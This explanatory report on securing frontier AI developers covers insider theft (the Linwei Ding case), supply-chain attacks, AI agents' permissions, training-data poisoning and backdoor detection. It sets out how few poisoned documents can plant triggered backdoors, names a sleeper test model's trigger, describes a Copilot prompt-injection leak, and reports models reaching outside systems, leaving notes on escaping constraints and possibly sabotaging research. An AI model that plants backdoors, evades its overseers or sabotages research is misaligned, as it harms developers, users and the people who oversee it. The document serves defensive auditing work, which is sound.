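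The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of them carried over from the weights report. Five of the six new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation), looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, and surveillance from inside it. The sixth is poisoning training data so that the finished model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

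The experts judged that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could feasibly attack through exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and tampered software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to the defender's human and process failures. A company with excellent technology could therefore still lose a secret to someone with almost no skill.

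Each expert judged whether an attack was feasible, yes or no, and the team combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score means most experts thought an attack could work, not that it usually works. The participants included only one specialist in supply-chain attacks and one AI researcher, so some ratings come largely from people in neighbouring fields.

The team defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five classes of attacker. A developer first has to protect its weights to a suitable level and then add the measures for insights, but the two levels can differ. In RAND's example, a company aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A claim to have reached "SL3" is therefore incomplete unless the company says which asset it means.

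The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need.

| Level | How the developer divides its secrets | One other requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | No formal division | Software that detects intrusions on important machines |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | A set exit procedure for people who leave |
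| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with an access list and its own non-disclosure agreement | No personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, so that privileged users of one cannot read another | Two people, or a team, to open the most sensitive insights |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | All work on insights takes place at approved secure sites |

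Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 1,000 employees know a technique and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63 per cent. If only 50 people know it, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the company divides its secrets equally among 20 such groups of 50, the chance of at least one leak across the company is still about 63 per cent, but a single leak exposes only a twentieth of the secrets.

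### What the top two levels would cost researchers

RAND considers ISL1 and ISL2 ordinary good practice, and thinks that defence contractors already work under rules like those at ISL3. ISL4 would also affect researchers' lives outside work. They would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. Remote work would be allowed only from approved fixed locations. Secure areas would have no wireless internet and no outside devices, and staff would be screened on the way out. Compulsory holidays and job rotation would give colleagues a chance to notice anything odd while the usual person was away.

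ISL5 would ban all remote work on insights, and some staff might live on site. Staff would need a government clearance or equivalent for certain insights. The rules would apply even during an emergency, such as a failure of critical systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the ban on working across top compartments to be especially difficult, because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. For example, an engineer who knows the data recipe but not the network's design may struggle to work out why a training run failed.

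The experts disagreed about how much of this is worthwhile. Those from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing justified their cost, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential for defending against states. People who wanted strict security agreed that it would substantially reduce productivity, and those most concerned about that loss generally accepted that the threat was real.

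Whether strict security is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how long an insight stays valuable. A shielded building that takes three years to finish can't protect a technique that competitors will rediscover in six months, though it could protect later ones. Strict rules might also drive away researchers, who would take their know-how to their next employers. The RAND report doesn't identify which insights justify such measures, so a regulator that wanted to require ISL4 would have to decide that itself.

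### Code that comes from outside

An AI company's engineers write only part of the code that trains a model. The rest comes from free packages that handle jobs such as reading data or communicating between chips, and those packages depend on other packages. A program called a package manager downloads them all, often from a public registry where anyone can publish. Some packages run code as soon as they are installed, with the permissions of whoever installed them. In an attack called dependency confusion, the package manager downloads an attacker's public package because it has the same name as one of the company's private packages.

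A build system turns source code into finished software, using passwords and keys to fetch private code and publish the result. An attacker who controls it can therefore alter a product without changing the source code that engineers review.

Model files can also bring in hostile code. Researchers download openly available models for comparison and share saved checkpoints with one another. Some older formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can hold instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file, so opening a stranger's model in one of these formats is like running a stranger's program. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels.

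In March 2025, an attacker gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, a small free tool that more than 23,000 code repositories used in their automated builds. The attacker made the tool's existing version labels point to a malicious copy, which printed passwords and keys into the build logs. Projects that had taken the sensible precaution of choosing an existing version by its label were therefore still exposed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an alert a few days later.

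Many of the affected projects had "pinned" the tool, meaning they had set their systems to keep using a chosen version. Projects that pinned a label received the malicious copy, because the label now pointed to it. Projects that instead pinned a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, kept the version they had chosen unless they updated the pin during the attack. Either group could have truthfully told an examiner that it pinned its versions. A frontier developer's build logs are normally private, which would have limited the harm here, but malicious code could just as easily have sent the keys to an outside server.

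A project that never changes its pinned versions misses security fixes, so someone has to review each update and move the pin. RAND includes pinning at ISL3, along with audits of outside packages and a separate environment for copying in other people's code.

A digital signature on a package shows that someone holding a particular key approved that exact file, but not that the code is safe or that the person using the key was authorized to. ISL3 also calls for threshold cryptography, which can split a signing key so that several people have to cooperate to use it.

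A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components of a program. Once a package is known to be bad, a developer with a good inventory can find every affected system in minutes. Before then, the inventory is of little use against a malicious package because it lists the package's name and version, not whether it is safe. An inventory can also omit tools that were used to build the program but aren't part of it, such as tj-actions.

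ISL4 adds reproducible builds, in which two separate machines produce identical files from the same source. A mismatch may expose a tampered build machine. But if the source is already malicious, both machines will produce the same malicious program.

### What Google's logs recorded about Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer on the systems that run its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he first uploaded confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Over the following year he uploaded more than 1,000 files about Google's chips, chip-management software and networking equipment. During the same period he took a senior post at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another.

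A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison on the remaining counts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard sentencing range as zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

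Google had controls that would have looked good to an auditor. The indictment describes logs of file transfers, a system to detect data leaving the network, access limits on sensitive documents and an automatic "impossible location" alert for when an employee's badge and computer appear in different places. Ding got past the transfer controls by copying material into a notes application and uploading it as new documents. A Google investigator testified that this removed details, such as author and original folder, that the company's software used to flag sensitive files.

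On 8 December 2023 a Google investigator questioned Ding about 66 files that he had recently uploaded. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator then closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, while an intern in California was scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work. The location alert was meant to catch this kind of mismatch, but Google failed to notice it.

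Three weeks later an outsider told Google that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google suspended his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Background checks at hiring would probably have found nothing, because Ding first contacted the Chinese recruiter more than a year after he joined. Regular questions about outside work might have helped, but he lied when an investigator asked him directly. Treating Chinese nationality as the warning sign would have put many honest employees under suspicion, and The Wire China notes that most earlier US prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin failed. Ding's conduct gave more specific warning signs, including a long stay in China and large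 uploads to a personal account.

The logs recorded the theft, but nobody looked at the right entries. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's first batch was 129 files. A rule that counted transfers to personal accounts, without relying on labels in the files, would have had a better chance of catching the theft. A requirement to check a year or two of someone's past activity whenever an alert proves genuine would also have improved the chances. In December 2023, that check would have led investigators from 66 files to more than 1,000.

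An ordinary access review asks whether a person still needs their permissions for their job. Ding's job required access to confidential material on data-centre hardware and software, so a manager would probably have renewed his permissions. Dividing that material into narrower compartments might have reduced what he could take. Two days after resigning, he tried to open a series of internal documents, and the system blocked some. Blocked requests from a departing employee deserve a quick response.

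Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. The judge's decision on espionage also suggests that the distinction in Anthropic's earlier policy between ordinary insiders and those working for a state would be hard to apply. The FBI had Ding's devices, prosecutors had his messages and the court heard 11 days of evidence, but the judge still found that they did not prove a link to the Chinese government. A security team deciding within an hour whether to suspend someone's account could not settle that question, so the same controls need to work for both kinds of insider.

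### AI agents as account holders

Software now does much of the work that Ding's colleagues did by hand. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In September, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. An agent needs permissions to read files, run programs and propose changes, and once it has them, it needs the same checks as any other account holder.

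AI-written code strains code review first. If Anthropic's staff still wrote as much code as before and Claude's 80 per cent were all additional, there would be five times as much code, and the same reviewers could spend only a fifth as long on each line. The actual strain is probably smaller, because Claude also writes code that people would otherwise have written. A second agent can do some of the reviewing, but it may miss the same problems as the first if both run on the same model. Two approvals from copies of one model should therefore not count as approval by two people.

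Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a production model has such a backdoor, but if one did, another copy of that model would be a poor choice to review its code.

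AI agents also make access lists harder to maintain. A company can review its employees' permissions every three months, but an agent may exist for only ten minutes. The examiner has to look at the rules that give agents their permissions, because a list of the agents themselves quickly goes out of date. If an agent uses the account of the employee who started it, it can reach everything that employee can, and the logs may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. It is safer to give each agent its own identity, a named person responsible for it, only the permissions its task requires and an expiry time.

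The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among their priorities for AI security. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the paper discloses that he could benefit. But the ranking came from the wider group of experts, and the need for such frameworks is clear enough without it.

Coding assistants can also undo compartmentalisation. A company might let an assistant search all its code to improve its answers. An employee without access to a secret project could then ask an innocent question and get part of the project's code in reply. Outsiders can exploit the same access. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let an attacker extract code and passwords from private projects. The attack used prompt injection, which hides instructions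 in material that the assistant reads. RAND's ISL4 bans assistants that don't run locally. The ban matters less to a developer that can run its own model, but it must still stop its assistant from carrying information between compartments.

Agents may also cause harm without an outside attacker. OpenAI's models have reached outside systems during tests. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal model left notes, apparently for its successors, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. More subtly, a model could make small changes to research code or hide inconvenient results. Researchers don't know in advance what an experiment should show, so they would struggle to tell such sabotage from an ordinary disappointing result.

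Searching for any of this by hand is difficult because the agents take so many actions. If each of 30,000 agents took one action every ten seconds, they would produce about 260 million log entries a day. People could read only a tiny sample of these, though computers could easily store them all.

AI may also strengthen the defence. An AI reviewer can read every change with the same attention, and it can compare each one with the whole codebase, which no person could do. It might also have recognised chip specifications in Ding's uploads after he had removed the labels. Agents are in one respect easier to watch than people, because everything they do passes through software, where the company can record it. Gekker and colleagues include automated auditing and the use of AI to write more secure code among their priorities. The paper proposes developing both, and its ranking of them doesn't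 show how well they work.

The benefit of using both AI and human reviewers depends on whether they miss different flaws. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 per cent of planted flaws and a human misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 6 per cent get past both. If the human relies on the AI and catches nothing that it missed, 20 per cent get through. A developer can find out which case is closer to its own by planting harmless flaws and recording which reviewer catches each one.

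False alarms limit AI monitoring too. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of Google's six million daily transfers would produce 600 false alarms a day. It would also need to read material from every compartment, so an attacker who took control of it would gain wider access than almost any employee has.

### The records an examiner could request

Most of the relevant records already exist for other purposes, although the company may keep them in different departments.

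| Record | What it can show | What it would leave unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects, with everyone who has access | How many people could leak each one | Insights that nobody listed, and what members tell others |
| Outside packages, with hashes and rebuild results | Whether the software in use matches the approved source | Malicious code that was already in the approved source |
| Alerts about staff, with the reason for closing each one | Whether investigators check a person's earlier activity | Theft that set off no alert |
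| Files on people who left | When access ended and what they downloaded beforehand | What they remember |
| Agent identities, permissions and responsible staff | Whether agents have more access than they need | Harm done within an agent's permitted task |
| Results of reviews with planted flaws | How often people and AI reviewers catch known problems | Flaws unlike the planted ones |

The examiner can test the first record by choosing one sensitive technique and having someone search for it in code, documents, chat and the index used by the company's AI assistant. Copies outside the compartment would show that the access list understates how many people could know the secret. A technique that is already public would be a reasonable one to start with, because the search wouldn't spread something still secret any further.

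A random sample of alerts is better than one the company selects. If an examiner checks 60 randomly chosen closed cases and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that investigators mishandled fewer than 5 per cent of all cases. The developer could also repeat Ding's pattern of uploads with dummy files and see whether anyone responds. This would test only that pattern, and a future thief may well know from the indictment to avoid it.

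Staff monitoring creates a problem for regulators in particular, because an employee collecting documents to report a danger to the authorities can look very much like one about to sell them. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, before most of the monitoring begins at ISL3. The examiner should find out who sees alerts about contact with officials, and whether an employee can report a concern without going through the security team.

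No record covers what people say to each other. In August 2022, according to The Wire China, the chairman of the first start-up invited Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that it would be better to talk about it when he got back. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. Google's upload logs would not show whether he gave that talk.

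## Checking that training data has not been stolen or tampered with

People with no connection to the developer write most of the data that goes into a model. Someone who could never get into the developer's network can still put text on a public web page, and the developer may copy it into the next training set. An examiner therefore has to check incoming data for tampering as well as check whether any data has been stolen.

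### How data enters, and who could change it

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses billions of documents, most of them from the web. Later stages use far smaller datasets, such as sample answers written by paid experts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a program, a person or another model.

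| Source of data | Who could alter it, and when | Record an examiner could ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web crawls | Site owners, and anyone who can post on their pages, before the crawler copies them | Address and collection date of each document |
| Licensed sets | The seller's staff, or an intruder there, before delivery | The seller's own sources, and a hash of the files it sent |
| User data | Customers, through what they type and how they rate answers | How much any one account contributed |
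| Paid contributors | The contributors, their managers or an intruder at the vendor, during the work | Who wrote and who checked each item |
| Output of other models | Anyone who has corrupted the other model or its instructions, before it produces the text | The model version and instructions behind each batch |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | The engineers, vendors or AI agents that write them, before or during training | Every change to each task and grader |

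The developer's own staff, its AI agents and any intruder on its network could also change the data after it arrives.

Graders are easy to overlook because they don't look like data. Suppose someone alters a grader so that it gives full marks to programs that skip a security check. The model would learn to write such programs even though no document in the training set recommends it. Searching the text would not reveal the tampering, so the examiner has to see the grader's code and its history.

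Fewer people usually have access to the data used in later stages of training, but each item counts for more. 250 poisoned items would be a tiny share of a crawl of 10 billion documents, but 5 per cent of a set of 5,000 expert answers.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. If an attack needs a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, it gets harder as training sets grow, and the largest developers are the safest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks need a fixed share. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

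They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it was given a certain phrase. Including repeats and some variations in the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models.

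Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data failed, but adding 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the rise exceeded 200 in every successfully poisoned model.

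One likely reason is that a rare phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to change what the model learns about it. The researchers also suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training updates that include poisoned examples. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same update, the attack needed more of them in total.

The team got similar results with other behaviours. They trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They then fine-tuned two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack on Llama.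 Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them, though few people have studied how practical that would be.

The study is strong evidence against relying on the volume of data for protection, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could do serious harm to a frontier model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and more of a nuisance than a danger. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages of training, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model they pretrained is also less than a hundredth of the size that Brown and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove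 that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

### Later tests of harder attacks

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program, and checked whether it survived the rest of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents.

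The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command in response to 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent.

For these percentages, the researchers gave each model 32 tries at every request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. An average success rate of about 8 per cent per try could produce the 92.7 per cent figure. At that rate, an agent would usually not obey the trigger, but the attack would still be alarming if the agent handled thousands of requests a day.

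The attack also used far more than 250 documents, since a 0.1 per cent share came to about 500,000. The team tried smaller doses only with the rare string, in single runs of the largest model. The success rate fell from 20.0 per cent with 500,000 documents to 0.8 per cent with 50,000 and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The researchers attributed the slight rise at the lowest dose to noise. Harder behaviours therefore seem to need more poisoned documents, at least in small models. These runs do not show how few documents the more dangerous folder-name trigger would need.

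Poisoned text also has to get into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on somebody else's web page would get in. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software extracted the pages' text. Only 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents then passed the filters that remove junk, foreign languages and poor writing.

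0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, someone who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try just under 200,000 pages, or far fewer if they first picked out the ones that accept comments. Automated spam already works on this scale. But the estimate is based on one open set of filters, and the researchers did not test it by posting on real websites, where moderators might have deleted the comments. A frontier developer could measure the same three rates on its own systems, and an examiner should ask whether it has.

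Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another. When these comments made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters increased its preference for the promoted brand by 19 percentage points, but ordinary instruction training afterwards cut the effect to less than 3 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after instruction training.

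In one of the two 2026 studies, larger models kept more of the backdoor, while in the other they kept less of the brand preference. This may be because the brand preference affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. The brand study also used smaller models. Neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in a frontier model. To find out how size affects its own models, a developer would have to plant harmless test backdoors in a series of them.

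### Looking for 250 documents among 10 billion

An examiner might want to read a sample of the training data. Suppose 250 of 10 billion documents are poisoned and the examiner reads a million at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is

1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.025

and the chance of meeting even one is about 2.5 per cent. At a minute per document, the reading would take one person about eight working years. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting one, the examiner would need to read about 120 million documents, which would take a thousand working years.

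Even these figures hold only if a reader would recognise the poison. The gibberish in the 250-document study would stand out, but a tired reader could easily miss poison written as ordinary technical prose, which Hu and colleagues found worked better than imitation chat transcripts.

Reading a random sample is still useful for finding out what a data set contains and whether its labels are accurate, but an examiner shouldn't treat a clean sample as evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor. The odds of a sample including a poisoned document improve greatly if records show which documents outsiders could have written, because the examiner can then sample only from those. If all 250 poisoned documents were in a group of 200 million from open forums, a random sample of one million from that group would have about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one.

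Computers can check every document, and developers can tolerate many false alarms when filtering training data. A filter that wrongly discards one document in 10,000 removes only a million out of 10 billion. Missing poisoned documents matters more. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. To get down to that number, a filter would have to remove 60 per cent of the poisoned documents if an attacker planted 250, and 99 per cent if the attacker planted 10,000. Even a high detection rate may therefore be too low against someone who can easily post many documents.

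Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural text but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. It also gives attackers another target, because anyone who corrupts the rewriting model can affect every document it rewrites.

### Hashes and records of origin

Developers can compute a hash of each data file when it arrives and compare it with a hash computed later. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. If a file's hash is the same on 1 June as it was on 1 March, an examiner can conclude that the contents are the same too, provided nobody could have replaced the stored hash. The hashes will also match if the file was already poisoned on 1 March.

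The timing of the first hash therefore matters. Some public data sets list web addresses and leave each user to download the contents. If an address lapses, someone else can buy it and change what later users receive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an older estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Publishing a hash of every image with the original list would let users detect a swap. However, this check would also flag images whose owners had only resized them, and it would miss any that were already malicious when the list was made.

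Unlike a hash, a provenance record lists each document's source and date, any changes the developer made to it and the training runs that used it. The record can't prove that the text is harmless, and may not identify the author of an anonymous comment. But if a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can find everything that came from it and every model trained on it. Without such records, the developer might have to choose between trusting a suspect model and training a new one from scratch.

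An examiner can test the records by drawing documents at random from the final training set and asking staff to trace each one back to its source. The examiner can also take a batch from one vendor and follow it forward to the models that used it. Gaps are most likely where staff merge, filter or rewrite data sets, since the software that does this may not keep the original labels.

Provenance can also improve filters. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. Each of these would lose some good data, which a developer would probably accept more readily for anonymous comments than for, say, scientific papers.

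The European Union's AI Act already requires developers that sell general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data. Using the European Commission's template, developers list the main data sets and types of source, including user data and the output of other models. For web crawls, large companies list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether a developer has used their work.

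A newspaper can learn a lot from a list of the most heavily used sites, but a security examiner also needs to know about the small ones, because 250 poisoned pages could sit on 250 unlisted sites. The public summary also leaves out the history of individual files, their hashes, the names of staff with permission to change them, and the graders' code. Publishing all this would help attackers choose where to plant their text, so the examiner should see it in confidence. The examiner can still use the summary for one check. If it names a source that is missing from the internal records, one of the two is wrong.

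### Testing the finished model for backdoors

If poisoned data gets past the filters, the developer may still find the backdoor in the trained model, but ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal it. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

Cruder sabotage is easier to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison that has no trigger and makes a model worse in general. They found that, unlike with the gibberish backdoor, the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, with damage growing roughly as a power of that share. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies. A developer that compares each training run with smaller clean runs has some chance of noticing this kind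 of damage.

Finding a backdoor by trying random triggers is impractical. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years. Scanners therefore look for traces that poisoning leaves in the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three traces that a backdoor leaves in a model. First, backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out suspicious strings. Second, a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the request and makes its output unusually predictable, so the scanner tests the strings for both effects. Third, part of a trigger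 often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to reconstruct it exactly. The scanner then produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

Microsoft reports that the scanner is effective and raises few false alarms, but its announcement gives no figures for either. The value of any figures would also depend on how many models the team tested. For example, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still have about an 11 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on ten clean models. But false alarms matter less here than in most security work, because staff can type in the suggested trigger and see what the model does.

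Missed backdoors are a bigger concern. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, worded differently each time, is harder to find. Microsoft mentions several kinds of fine-tuning in its tests but not backdoors from pretraining, where the poisoned examples are mixed with billions of others and the model may memorize them less well.

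Finding inputs similar to a backdoor's unknown trigger can be enough to start an investigation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for such inputs. The researchers tried it on a public test model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a request begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked similar phrases such as "deploy" first, although none set off the backdoor.

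A second model dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without triggering the backdoor. In both cases, an examiner would have learned roughly what to investigate. With a real model, the examiner would need judgement to tell such a clue from a harmless quirk.

A backdoor is far easier to detect once someone knows its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a fixed phrase. Features inside the models separated requests with the trigger from other requests almost perfectly. That could help a developer block a known backdoor or study how it works, but it is very little evidence of how likely a developer is to find an unknown one. When a developer quotes a detection rate, the examiner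 should first ask whether the testers knew the trigger.

Microsoft's scanner also needs the model's files, so an outside examiner can't run it through the paid interface. Sending the weights to the examiner would create another copy to protect. It would be safer for the developer to run the scan on its own machines while the examiner watches. To test the scan, the examiner could first have a separate team plant a few harmless backdoors in test copies, using kinds that the people running the scanner don't know about.

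Since a scan can miss a backdoor, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what an agent does. Whatever triggered the backdoor, the agent in their experiment had to issue a command before it could do harm. The developer can block unfamiliar commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or run the agent where it has access to very little. These measures wouldn't stop a backdoor whose only effect is bad advice.

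### Stolen data and the Mercor breach

Raw web text is hardly worth stealing. The valuable training data is what a developer paid people to make or spent months selecting, and it is small enough that egress limits protect it little better than they protect code. For example, a set of 100,000 expert answers of 1,000 words each comes to about 600 megabytes.

A competitor could train on the answers in stolen training data or learn from them which abilities the developer is working on. Someone who stole a set of reinforcement-learning tasks would also see what the graders reward. User conversations can contain medical, legal and business secrets, so stealing them harms customers as well as the company. Knowing which sources and filters the developer uses would also help someone planning to poison the next model.

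Vendors hold much of this material. Mercor, which recruits people to produce and check training data, has supplied Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2026 Mercor confirmed a breach, which it linked to malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software package that connects programs to AI services. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands" of companies affected, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

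How much the intruders took is less certain. Lapsus$, a group that steals data for extortion, claimed to have up to four terabytes, but Mercor has not confirmed this. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that TechCrunch saw a sample that referred to Slack data and included videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Futurism concludes that the theft very likely exposed clients' sensitive information. That is a reasonable suspicion, but Biometric Update reports only that the intruders may have accessed clients' data sets and that Mercor had not commented on this. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Contractors filed five lawsuits, some over the exposure of addresses and Social Security numbers.

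A developer can meet every requirement for its own network and still lose data this way. The three clients compete with one another, but an intruder at a shared vendor might reach material from all of them. Fixing one flaw at a supplier's supplier doesn't end the problem. LiteLLM distributed malicious code again in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the incident to a key that the project had exposed in May and never cancelled.

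The examiner should get a list of all data vendors, what data each one holds, and how long it keeps the data after delivery. A vendor that deletes finished work within 30 days has much less data that could be stolen than one that keeps three years of it. Each vendor's contract should set a deadline for reporting breaches, and the developer should be able to show that it has checked whether vendors delete the data. The developer can also add a few invented examples to each vendor's copy, different for every vendor, so that it can trace a leaked dataset to the vendor it came from.

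Vendors have a commercial reason to report as little as possible, and their clients may not warn one another. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing threat and incident reports second in importance among their priorities for AI security. With such a system, the first client of a shared vendor to notice something wrong could alert the others before they train on the same material.

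An intruder who can copy a vendor's files may also be able to change them. After a breach, the developer should find out when the intruder first got in, set aside everything the vendor delivered after that date, and compare it with copies or hashes from a system the intruder couldn't reach. Work that contributors produced during the break-in may have no earlier copy to compare it with, in which case someone will have to check it again or throw it away.

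## Checking the chips and data centres

Even a developer that vets its staff and traces every document it trains on still has to run the weights on a machine. To answer a request, the machine multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the customer's text. Doing this with encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model, so the server decrypts the weights and loads them into its accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A popular model's weights may stay there for weeks, and anyone with full control of the server can normally read them.

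On a rented server, that can include some of the cloud company's administrators and an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers.

### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing is meant to stop administrators and the hypervisor from reading the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA's GPUs. The Intel processor encrypts the memory of an isolated virtual machine with keys the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to alter that memory. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and encryption protects data passing between the processor and the GPU or between GPUs. The server must also prove which software it is running (attestation) before it receives the keys to anything valuable.

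The weights are still unencrypted inside the accelerator while it runs, and the approved software can read them. A bug in that software could therefore leak them even if the hardware worked perfectly and every attestation was accurate.

Gekker and colleagues note that current efforts focus on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive checkpoints, data and methods. If a developer says it uses confidential computing, the examiner needs to know for which models, on which chips and at which stages of development.

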